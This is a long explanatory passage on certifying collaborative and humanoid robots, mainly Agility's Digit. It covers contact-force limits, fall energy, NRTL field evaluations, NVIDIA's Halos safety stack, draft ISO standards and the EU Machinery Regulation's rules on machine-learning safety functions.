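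Speed strongly affects how hard a robot hits. When Fraunhofer IPA tested a small humanoid, its hand struck downwards with about 190 newtons at normal speed. Halving the duration of the movement raised the force to about 500 newtons, well above the threshold for a person's hand.

The pressure limits account for the shape of the gripper and workpiece. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 200 newtons per square centimetre on an edge of half a square centimetre. An arm that passes the force test with a soft pad could therefore injure someone with a metal bracket at the same speed.

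### When the installation changes but the arm does not

An integrator might install a certified arm to move plastic bottles at up to 2 metres per second, using the separation distance of 1.34 metres from the table. Suppose the factory later fits a gripper that is 0.3 metres longer. If the arm's first joint turns at 370 degrees per second, the extra length alone adds 1.9 metres per second at the tip. If nobody updates the tool's position in the controller's settings, the speed limit applies to the wrong point.

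A heavier load can lengthen the arm's stopping time. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the separation distance at 2 metres per second rises from 1.34 to 1.86 metres. The 2025 edition includes a safety function that keeps the robot's stopping distance within a set limit, which could help. But the controller has a load setting, and an incorrect value could make its estimate of the stopping distance wrong.

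A new task can invalidate the risk assessment without any change to the hardware. Suppose someone connects a language-model planner to the arm and asks the planner to open cardboard boxes, and it has the arm pick up a knife. The integrator's contact tests used a rounded gripper and a plastic bottle, so they no longer apply. Since ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program and the workpieces, the planner has changed the application that the integrator assessed.

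The arm's own certificate is unaffected in all three cases. Its protective stop is still as reliable as SGS or another certifier found it, and its cables and brakes have not changed. But the assessment that allowed people to work beside the arm was for a different gripper, load or task.

Separation monitoring avoids part of this problem, because the arm slows down for a person whatever plan it is executing. This is an advantage of a robot like the MR-1 over one that relies on gentle contact. But the robot has to measure the distance from the tip of the knife, not from the gripper. An object can also slip out of the gripper. A bottle released at a height of 1 metre while moving horizontally at 10 metres per second lands about 4.5 metres away, well beyond the 3.34 metres of separation that the formula requires.

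Reassessing every task by hand would remove the advantage of a planner that can write a new one in seconds. Any change to an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment, and Bajrami and colleagues found that this requirement alone made companies reluctant to change a working installation. They also cite a survey of German integrators in which 43.8% of the reported problems with introducing such robots related directly to risk assessment. An installer could instead assess a range of tasks in advance, such as moving blunt, cool objects of up to 2 kg within a marked area, but another mechanism would then have to keep the planner within that range.

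## Certifying Digit, a robot that can fall

When a protective stop cuts power to an arm bolted to the floor, brakes usually hold the joints still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If they lose power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect.

Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics in Oregon that carries bins and parts in warehouses and factories, has this problem. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility operates at nine customer sites, including ones run by the logistics company GXO and by Toyota, and has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. All earlier models have had to work behind barriers. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is the first designed to work without them.

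### From a remote stop to a fenced workcell

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added safeguards to Digit one after another. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop, so safety depended on someone watching the robot and pressing a button in time.

Agility then added an external safety controller, a separate device that communicated with the robot. Safety systems normally stop a machine when they lose contact with it, because they can no longer confirm that it is safe. Stopping a conveyor belt loses some production, but losing contact with Digit made it fall, so a communication fault became a new hazard. If each robot lost its connection once in 1,000 hours, a warehouse with 150 robots working 20 hours a day would have three falls a day.

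The next version carried its safety controller on board. This programmable logic controller, a simple industrial computer, can step in if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. As in Simplex, a simple, trusted controller guards a complicated one. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives the controller's performance level as PL d, the same as the MR-1's safety functions.

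Agility also changed how Digit stops. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop first brings the machine to a controlled halt. According to heise online, Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Digit now stops the same way when it loses communication. Agility announced these features in March 2025. It also gave the customer's staff a control pendant so that they could intervene themselves.

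A category 1 stop works only if the battery, motors and balancing software keep running until the stop is complete. If a knee motor has just failed, leaving the power on may not keep the robot upright. The controller's PL d rating covers how reliably it triggers the stop, but not whether the legs can carry it out.

Agility concluded that these measures were not enough to protect people nearby, so every humanoid it has deployed works in a workcell, an area enclosed by barriers. The barriers keep people away from where the robot might land if it falls.

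In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes the barriers as about waist high, so the upper half of a falling robot could come down across the top. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, has also described "10-by-20" plexiglass enclosures, presumably measured in feet. A robot in the middle of one would be only 1.5 metres from the long walls. If a robot 1.75 metres tall fell sideways from there, its head could hit the wall, so the wall has to withstand that impact.

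### The field evaluation

In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had passed a safety evaluation at a customer's e-commerce warehouse. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* identifies the robot as Digit 4 and reports Agility's claim that no other humanoid had passed such an independent evaluation on a customer's line. Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos para trabajar* (2026) instead connects the evaluation with Digit 5, which Agility had not yet released.

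A nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) performs such an evaluation. NRTLs are private laboratories that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises as competent to test certain kinds of equipment. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, the laboratory's staff visit the site and look for mechanical hazards, shock hazards and hazards from interaction with people. They check the equipment against safety standards and OSHA's General Duty Clause, which requires the employer, here the company that runs the warehouse, to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards.

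Agility lists six standards that it considers a foundation for using humanoids in workplaces, including ISO 12100 on risk assessment, ISO 13849, ISO 10218, and American standards for machinery and industrial mobile robots. But it doesn't name the laboratory or say which standards the laboratory applied. No safety standard specifically for mobile robots that have to balance existed at the time, so the laboratory could not have checked Digit against one.

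Agility notes that NRTL field evaluations are site-specific. The laboratory examines a robot as installed, with particular barriers, loads and neighbouring machines. Because Digit 4 worked behind barriers, the result is not evidence that it could safely work beside people.

The same article calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which is misleading. OSHA recognised the laboratory, and the laboratory evaluated one installation, but neither step is government approval of the robot. Agility's claim to have a repeatable process for passing evaluations is more plausible, although one success is little evidence for it.

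Agility also says the result allowed it to extend Digit's work from automated putwalls (racks for sorting orders) to recycling totes (plastic bins). It does not say whether the laboratory assessed the new task. If the laboratory did not, someone would need to check whether the bins, routes and nearby machinery created new hazards, even within the same building.

### What a second site would have to show again

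A second warehouse could reuse the failure data for Digit's safety controller, the design documents and the test procedures, provided the robot was the same version. It would still need new evidence on several points:

- **Floor:** whether slopes, joints, cables or wet patches could make the robot trip or slip.
- **Barriers:** whether they stand far enough away, or are strong enough, to protect people from a falling robot and its load.
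- **Loads:** how heavy the bins are, how full they get and what would happen if one fell.
- **Other machines:** whether a conveyor keeps pushing bins towards Digit after it has stopped.
- **Communication:** whether the stop signal reaches the robot everywhere it works.
- **Charging:** whether the dock and its wiring protect people from electric shock.
- **Access:** how staff enter the workcell, and how they make a fallen robot safe before they lift it.

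Some of these checks are quick, but others could require changes to the installation, such as moving a barrier that stands within the robot's falling distance.

### Digit 5 leaves the workcell

Agility is aiming for what it calls "cooperative safety" with Digit 5, meaning that the robot can share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers. The reason is commercial, as Diez told the reporter that a customer can't put 150 robots into a warehouse and build walls around each one.

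The robot has cameras, depth sensors and inertial sensors, which measure its movement. AI software uses the data to detect people. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Agility's press release, which says the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* and Punto Informatico report that a separate safety controller triggers the appropriate response if someone gets dangerously close.

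The MR-1 can slow down for anything that comes near it. Digit walks down aisles and constantly passes shelves, pallets and pillars, so sitting down for each of them would be impractical. In the McKinsey interview, Agility says the robot must first recognise that it has met a human and not a stone pillar. This puts an AI model inside the safety function, so even a reliable controller may not respond if the model mistakes a person for a pillar.

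Digit's record so far offers little evidence on this point. Even if none of its safety functions had failed dangerously in 65,000 hours, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/65,000 by the formula for harmless trials used earlier. That is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 46 times the upper limit for PL d. More importantly, Digit spent those hours behind barriers, where it rarely had to respond to a person. Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs remain less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people.

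### The energy of a fall, and the time to sit

Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall. As an illustration, suppose that its centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor when it stands and 0.2 metres above it after a fall. The fall releases an energy of

*E* = *mgh* = 129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 1,010 joules.

This is about twice the kinetic energy of the unloaded arm moving at 10 metres per second in the earlier example. An earlier Digit weighed about 65 kg, so the same drop would have released half as much energy. Agility is therefore removing the barriers around a robot that can do more damage when it falls than the earlier model could.

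If the robot fell on a person, the floor and the robot's own structure would absorb some of this energy, but the force on the person could still be high. If a part of the robot with an effective mass of 20 kg hit someone's abdomen at 4 metres per second, the spring model used for the arm would give a peak force of about 1,460 newtons, compared with a pain threshold of 220 newtons for the abdomen.

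If the robot is already seated, its centre of mass might have only 0.3 metres left to drop, which reduces the energy of a fall to about 380 joules. The leg motors absorb the other 630 joules as the robot lowers itself. Infobae reports that Digit 5 can stay seated with its motors off, which makes it safer for workers to approach. Sitting is therefore a safe state that doesn't depend on powered balance. A robot that stops walking but stays standing has to keep balancing, so a motor or software failure could still make it fall while someone is next to it.

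Before sitting, the robot also has to put any box it is holding on the shelf or lower it, and either takes time. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg and can reach 2.2 metres. A box of that mass falling to the floor from that height releases about 490 joules, more than the seated robot would if it fell.

Agility hasn't published how long Digit 5 takes to sit. Suppose it needs 0.3 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit down. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 3.7 metres in that time. If the robot falls on the way down, its head could land 1.8 metres away, so the person should be at least 5.5 metres away when the robot detects them. Someone who steps out of a side aisle 2 metres away would reach the robot after 1.25 seconds, while it was still lowering itself. Stopping would be quicker, so it might be the better response in that case, even though the robot would have to keep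 its balance.

Sitting also has to begin before the robot has lost its balance. A rough model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum with its mass a distance *l* above the ankles:

θ″ = (*g*/*l*) sin θ,

where θ is the angle of lean and θ″ its acceleration. If the power fails when the robot is leaning by 5 degrees, and *l* is 1 metre, the robot hits the floor after about 1.1 seconds. A sitting movement that takes 2 seconds can't be the response to a dead battery. It has to be a precaution that the robot takes while everything still works.

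### Sensors outside the robot

Sensors elsewhere in the building could give the robot more time by detecting people around corners. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has partnered with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety equipment. FORT provides both a handheld pendant for stopping a robot and systems that let Digit detect people beyond the reach of its own sensors.

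The chip company NVIDIA has published a design of this kind, the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which developers can adapt. Cameras on the site track people and vehicles. The software combines their views, discards old messages and passes the rest to a program that can slow or stop a robot. A monitor checks for signs that the cameras have become unreliable, such as dim lighting or a blocked lens. If it finds any, the robot goes back to its onboard safety functions.

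In NVIDIA's example, an automated forklift loads a trailer. Its onboard sensors tend to mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it keeps stopping. When external cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's own protection until a worker enters. This lets the forklift work faster but leaves no second safeguard for a person the cameras miss. Neither Agility nor FORT has announced such a function for Digit. If they use external sensors only to add stops, Digit's own protection stays on even when those sensors miss a person.

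Like the old external controller, outside sensors depend on a connection to the robot, which can fail. The category 1 stop makes a lost connection less dangerous than it used to be, but a network fault could still make all the robots in a fleet of 500 stop or sit down at once, some of them perhaps in front of an emergency exit.

### What NVIDIA supplies, and what has been certified

Digit 5's person detection runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, an industrial computer for AI. Part of its chip is a "safety island" with its own power supply, clocks and connections, physically separate from the part that runs large AI models. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3, the third of four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety. SIL 3 roughly corresponds to PL e. Digit's own safety level still depends on the whole chain from sensor to motor.

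Halos is NVIDIA's collection of safety software and services for robots. Its operating system, Halos Core, collects hardware error reports and can isolate safety-critical programs from ordinary ones. Agility uses Halos Core with IGX Thor in its own system for detecting people.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that assesses whether a customer has integrated these products correctly. The laboratory issues an inspection certificate, which the customer takes to a separate certifier such as TÜV Rheinland, SGS or UL Solutions. The certifier can rely on earlier assessments of NVIDIA's components and concentrate on what the customer has added. For Digit, the laboratory's work covers safety software, AI components and cybersecurity.

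NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the products whose use it inspects. It quotes the head of the American National Standards Institute as saying that accreditation confirms the laboratory's competence and impartiality. Even so, the outside certifier is the more important check, particularly if it re-examines some of the evidence instead of just accepting the inspection certificate.

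The evidence for the different parts is at different stages:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Halos Core | Certified to automotive safety standards; robotics version in early access |
| IGX Thor's safety island | Designed to be capable of SIL 3 |
| Forklift system for loading trailers | Safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland |
| Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity | In NVIDIA's inspection programme |
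| Digit 5 as a complete robot | Third-party certification planned |

Only the last row concerns the robot that people would stand next to. An operating system that meets an automotive standard can still run a person detector that fails in a dark aisle.

Agility has not announced a certificate for Digit 5. On 11 November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) described the robot as still in development. The schedule has slipped since August, when eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that the first units would reach customers in December 2026. By the September launch, Agility expected early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. Agility also expects the robot to carry the CE mark, which is required for sale in the European Union.

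### Rules for AI in safety functions

Certifiers have few detailed rules for judging an AI model that detects people. One of the documents NVIDIA's laboratory uses for Digit is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Technical reports provide information and set no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. NVIDIA has a leading role in writing the specification, and Agility contributes.

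Agility Robotics wants the specification to address two matters, the first of which is measurement. Developers should measure how well a model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures. They should also identify what causes those failures and tell users about the remaining risk. For Digit 5, a certifier would want separate results for people who are crouching or partly hidden behind a pallet, not just a single accuracy score.

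The other is monitoring after deployment. A model that did well in tests may do worse when warehouse staff start wearing different jackets. Developers should keep collecting evidence after the robot is certified so that they can notice and correct such a decline.

The detector in the earlier calculation missed one approach in 1,000, which at ten approaches an hour is one miss every 100 hours. Suppose 70% of its misses happen when the images are poor, and a monitor recognises 90% of those poor images in time to stop the robot. The monitor then prevents 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the misses. In most of the remaining 37%, the image was good but the model was wrong. The robot would still miss a person about once every 270 hours, which is far too often for PL d.

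These are Agility's proposals, and the published specification may differ. It will also have to specify how much evidence is enough. Both companies would benefit from rules that their products can meet, but they probably know more than most about how such products fail.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots like Digit. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs or wheels, so the standard could cover four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancing robots as well as humanoids. Agility contributes to this standard and to a related American technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108.

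The draft covers significant hazards during intended use and misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A standard for fixed arms can treat cutting power as the end of most hazards, but a balancing robot may fall when it loses power. A standard for balancing robots therefore needs to address how the robot reaches a stable position, how long that takes and what happens if a leg fails on the way.

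Like ISO 10218, the draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely, or the hazards of certain conditions and loads, such as freezers, explosive atmospheres, acids and molten metal.

These limits matter for a robot that takes its tasks from an AI planner. A stockroom closed to customers could count as an industrial environment, but the adjoining shop would not, so a harmless request to take a box to the till would move Digit outside the standard's scope. So would a plan that sent it to fetch a drum of acid.

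Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a second part on integrating such robots into applications, a division similar to that in ISO 10218. Until Part 2 exists, a warehouse could buy a robot that meets Part 1 but have no dedicated standard for deciding how far people should stay from it or where it can sit down without blocking an aisle.

In June 2026, Part 1 was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO's committee had begun reviewing a committee draft. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before ISO can approve and publish the final text. If those steps take about two years, ISO would publish it in 2028, after the planned general release of Digit 5. Delays are possible, as the long revision of ISO 10218 shows. Until then, certifiers can assess Digit 5 against existing standards, but they will have to use their own judgement about falls.

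For robots outside industry, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and devices that help people walk, and ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. Agility Robotics objects that humanoids blur the line between industrial and service robots, and a wider scope does not settle that objection. The same machine could unload a lorry in the morning under one standard and stock shelves among customers in the afternoon under another. Agility also expects that robots among the public will need much more advanced safety technology, and more evidence that it works. For example, Digit 5's safe state is to sit down when someone approaches. That may be sensible in a warehouse with trained adults, but in a home a toddler could be on the floor behind the robot.

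## The EU Machinery Regulation and learned safety functions

Standards like the one ISO is drafting for balancing robots are voluntary, but anyone who sells a robot in the European Union must comply with EU machinery law. From 20 January 2027, that law is Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive. The new law requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use certain kinds of machine learning, but lawyers and engineers disagree about which kinds. The interpretation could determine whether an outside body has to assess the person detector in a robot like Digit 5.

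### From the risk assessment to the CE mark

The European Union's regulation contains a long list of essential health and safety requirements. A manufacturer brings a machine to market in five steps:

1. Assess the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them.
2. Design the machine to meet every essential requirement that applies to it.
3. Compile a technical file that shows how it meets them.
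4. Complete a conformity assessment, alone or with an outside body.
5. Sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The declaration makes the manufacturer legally responsible for the machine's compliance. The manufacturer has to keep the technical file for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code or programming logic if they need it to check the machine. But the regulation defines source code as written in a programming language that people can understand, and neural network weights hardly fit that definition. An inspector would probably learn more about a VLA from its test records than from its weights.

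The first step is harder for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. Foreseeable misuse of a conventional arm might mean someone reaching past a guard to free a jammed part. People will predictably ask a robot with a language-model planner to do many things the manufacturer never intended, and the manufacturer can turn to a warning in the handbook only after other remedies.

The regulation sets specific requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. Unlike a planner, a VLA that turns images straight into movements has no plan to display. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

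A bare arm counts as partly completed machinery, so its maker instead supplies a technical file, assembly instructions and a "declaration of incorporation". Whoever builds the arm into a finished machine must then complete the five steps, even if they are a factory building the machine only for its own use.

### Who carries out the assessment

For most robots, the manufacturer assesses its own product, so the CE mark alone does not show that anyone else has assessed it. If an outside organisation took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The regulation calls these organisations notified bodies because national authorities notify the EU that they are competent to carry out these assessments.

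Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not in Annex I, which includes most robots | Manufacturer |
| Part B, such as separately sold person-detecting devices and logic units for safety functions | Manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Part A, including some learned safety functions | Notified body |

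Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has recognised for a particular law. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

The manufacturer chooses whether a notified body examines a representative design, approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system, or checks each machine individually.

Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to perform a safety function. A safety component here is a product sold separately, and it can consist entirely of software. The other category covers machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately. For these machines, the notified body has to assess only the built-in system. A robot maker doesn't need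 a second outside assessment just because it installs a component that has already been assessed.

Products belong in Part A if they pose a serious inherent risk and, for example, no harmonised standards cover them or the methods for assessing their risks are uncertain. Learned safety functions currently meet both conditions. The Commission can move a category to Part B, so better standards could eventually let manufacturers assess these systems themselves.

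Harmonised standards for AI safety features may take a while. The Commission asked for them in January 2025. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the representative of the European standards organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI that April, and remarked that few machines seemed to use AI for safety. The Commission also told the group that late standards would not exempt Part B products from an outside assessment. By April 2026, experts had nearly finished comparing around 670 older standards with the new law, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission plans to mark gaps in those standards, for instance on AI. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, confirms that harmonised standards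 on AI for machinery are still missing but the essential requirements apply in full.

Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire. If a product also has to meet the new AI requirements, the manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

### What counts as "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover networks whose parameters are fixed after training, as they are in most AI models in machines.

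Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, in which the test is whether a system can behave adaptively, regardless of when it learned. Its example is a fixed neural network that monitors factory equipment for anomalies. The network's responses to new patterns come from training and were not programmed by anyone, so it can be unpredictable even though it has stopped learning. Intertek refers to "expert interpretations" but names no expert or official who shares its view. It also sells assurance services for AI systems and would gain customers if the broad reading were correct. In a shorter summary on its own site, Intertek says only that such models may be covered.

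The wording somewhat supports the narrow reading. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The rules on risk assessment also mention the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests change after sale.

The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) explain the law's aims but don't set rules, and they can support either side. Recital 55 excludes "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network can no longer learn, so it seems to meet the first half of this description. But the second half fits it badly, because its behaviour comes from training examples, and the word "and" suggests that software has to meet both halves to be excluded.

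Recital 54 justifies including these systems in Annex I by citing their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A fixed person detector also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. If it misses people in dark clothing, it will continue to do so because it no longer learns.

The narrow reading would also leave the two categories nearly empty. The regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. A detector that freely changed its own criteria while operating could hardly comply. One that learned only to stop the machine more often might, but few companies would want to sell it. The law's wording slightly supports the narrow reading, but its purpose supports the broad one.

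Official guidance has not settled the matter. A group of experts is writing a guide to the regulation. IBF Solutions' web page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which follows the guide's progress, reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even the finished guide won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

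For a person detector with fixed parameters, the practical effect of the dispute depends on how the detector reaches the market:

| Detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Notified body, until harmonised standards cover it fully | Notified body |
| Built into the robot by its maker | Manufacturer | Notified body, for the detector system only |

On either reading, a detector sold separately needs an outside assessment for now, because it falls under Part B even if Part A does not cover it. The dispute matters most for a detector that a robot maker develops for its own robot. The narrow reading is odd in this case, because the same network would need an outside assessment if it were sold separately but not if the maker built it into its own humanoid.

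A cautious manufacturer would go to a notified body anyway. If the broad reading is wrong, the manufacturer has paid for an unnecessary assessment. A manufacturer that wrongly relies on the narrow reading has sold robots without a compulsory assessment and may have to withdraw or recall them.

### When a change makes someone else the manufacturer

A robot can change a great deal after its sale. The regulation attaches new duties to a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. The definition has three conditions, and all of them have to hold:

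*Unforeseen* ∧ *MoreDangerous* ∧ *NeedsProtection* ⇒ *Substantial*.

- *Unforeseen*: the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- *MoreDangerous*: the change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- *NeedsProtection*: the change requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

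Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A factory that does so needs its own risk assessment, technical file and declaration, and has to use a notified body wherever the original manufacturer would have needed one. It doesn't have to repeat tests on machines in the same line that the change doesn't affect.

Fitting the gripper from the earlier example, which was 0.3 metres longer than the old one, could be a substantial modification if the robot's maker had not foreseen it. It probably is one if the factory has to add a laser scanner and reprogram the safety controller to keep people far enough away. If correcting the tool length in the settings is enough, the modification probably isn't substantial, although the factory still has to check the separation distance. A heavy tool that could tip over a mobile robot might count because of the stability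 condition, even if the control system stays the same.

Software fits the definition of a substantial modification less well. If a customer replaces the planner with one that is more likely to put hot pans on wooden benches, this creates a fire hazard, but the obvious remedy is a better rule in the planner. It is unclear whether such a rule is a "protective device", and if it isn't, the customer may have made the robot more dangerous without making a substantial modification.

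Giving a robot a new task may not count as modifying it. If a user asks for boxes to be opened and the planner has the robot pick up a knife, nobody has altered the machine. The question is then whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the request. A manufacturer that advertised the robot as able to handle any household or warehouse job would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen this one.

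The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on a manufacturer's duties as soon as they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who loads different control software should therefore be more careful than a factory that does the same. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt, so someone who installs an experimental AI model on a robot at home doesn't take on these duties, even if the result is dangerous.

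The machine itself must identify the software it needs to operate safely and record any intervention in that software. It must also keep a five-year log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale.

### Three designs

Suppose an AI planner directs a robot arm, while a conventional safety controller with no machine learning limits the arm's speed and stops it when someone comes too close. The finished machine isn't in Annex I, so its manufacturer, often an integrator, assesses all of it, and no outside body has to examine the planner. If the integrator bought the controller separately, the controller's maker has already had to assess it under the rules for logic units.

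The manufacturer's risk assessment still has to cover what the planner might do, including dangers that the controller can't detect. The regulation defines a safety function by the protective measure it serves. If only the planner's training to refuse keeps the arm from handing someone a knife, that refusal may count as a safety function, and the planner could fall under Part A. The same applies to RoboGuard, whose first stage is a language model, if a manufacturer relies on it to reduce a risk. It would usually be easier to avoid this problem by keeping knives out of the arm's reach.

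In the second design, a learned detector recognises people and triggers the stop, as Agility intends for Digit 5, so the safety function clearly depends on machine learning. On the broad reading, a notified body assesses the detector system and the manufacturer assesses the rest of the robot. It isn't obvious where the detector system ends. A correct detection doesn't protect anyone if the robot then takes too long to sit down, so a useful assessment would have to cover the robot's response as well as the camera and the network. For software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep them for a year, which could help to explain why a robot didn't stop.

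A learned detector doesn't automatically need assessment by a notified body, even on the broad reading. If a conventional scanner already guarantees the separation distance, and the detector only slows the robot earlier so that it stops less often, the detector improves productivity, and the risk assessment must not rely on it to reduce risk.

The third design is a robot whose VLA is updated every month, while a conventional controller handles safety. Because the manufacturer plans these updates, they are not substantial modifications, but its original risk assessment should cover them. The manufacturer cannot assess the movements of a model that has not been trained yet. It can assess limits that hold for every version, such as a top speed, a maximum load and a closed-off area, provided the controller enforces them whatever the VLA does. It would then have to test each new version to show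 that those limits are still sufficient. For example, an update that teaches the robot to pour boiling water would introduce a hazard that limits on speed and load were not meant to address.

Monthly updates become much harder to manage if the VLA ensures a safety function, for example because the robot relies on it alone to move gently near people. A notified body that has examined one design would normally have to approve any change that could affect the design's safety. With monthly updates, that could mean twelve approvals a year. Approval of the manufacturer's whole quality system might suit such a product better, because the notified body then judges how the manufacturer develops and tests each version. Much would depend on how strict that process was.

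Whether an update counts as a substantial modification can also depend on who installs it. If a customer replaces the VLA with another company's model, the manufacturer probably did not plan for the change, and the customer has to check the other two conditions.

### What remains of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. As first adopted, it would have applied those requirements directly to machinery, alongside the machinery law, and all its rules were to apply by August 2027.

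*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery in July 2026. If an AI system counts as high-risk because of its role in machinery, only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to it directly, including the one that classifies it. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

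The Machinery Regulation's start date is still January 2027. From then, a learned safety function will have to meet the existing machinery requirements, with assessment by a notified body where Part A applies. However, there may be no detailed legal requirements for its training data for up to 18 months after that.

Until harmonised machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the corresponding requirements. The first of these standards, EN 18286, received official recognition in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions. It covers quality management, so it can help a company organise its testing, but complying with it doesn't show how often a detector misses a person.

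The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system is high-risk because of machinery if it is either a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and the law also requires an outside assessment of the product. The guidelines are not final and predate the July changes, but both conditions remain.

The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, including AI that has no safety purpose but whose failure would endanger people or property. One example in the draft guidelines is software that makes a gas heater more efficient but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed. A robot's planner could qualify for the same reason, but it isn't high-risk if the robot needs no outside assessment.

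The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether the new requirements planned for 2028 apply. On the narrow reading, a fixed person detector built into a robot needs no notified body, so it would also fail the AI Act's second condition. The new requirements would then not cover it, even though failing to detect a person could be fatal.

Other parts of the AI Act can still apply to a robot. Identifying people remotely by their faces could make a robot high-risk, and the full requirements would then apply from December 2027. A detector that only registers that someone is present doesn't identify anyone. Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the one behind a planner, have separate duties on transparency, copyright and similar matters, but these don't establish that a particular robot is safe.

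### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots. It relies more on the employer's general duty to keep the workplace safe and on site evaluations like Digit's. Such an evaluation can cover the actual floor, barriers and conveyors, which a European manufacturer can only anticipate, but a software update could make it outdated. EU countries can also set their own rules to protect workers who install or use machines, so a CE mark doesn't release an employer from responsibility for the workplace.

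China has national standards for humanoids as a class, and reports in December 2026 described a proposal for a mandatory ethics standard. The EU's Annex I has no category for humanoids. A humanoid without a learned safety function goes through the same self-assessment as an ordinary arm, even if it is heavy and can fall over, while a small fixed arm may need assessment by a notified body if a neural network triggers its stop. Rules for humanoids as a class can address falls directly, but they may miss a wheeled robot that uses the same planner and makes the same mistakes.

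## Turning the limits of permitted use into a check at run time

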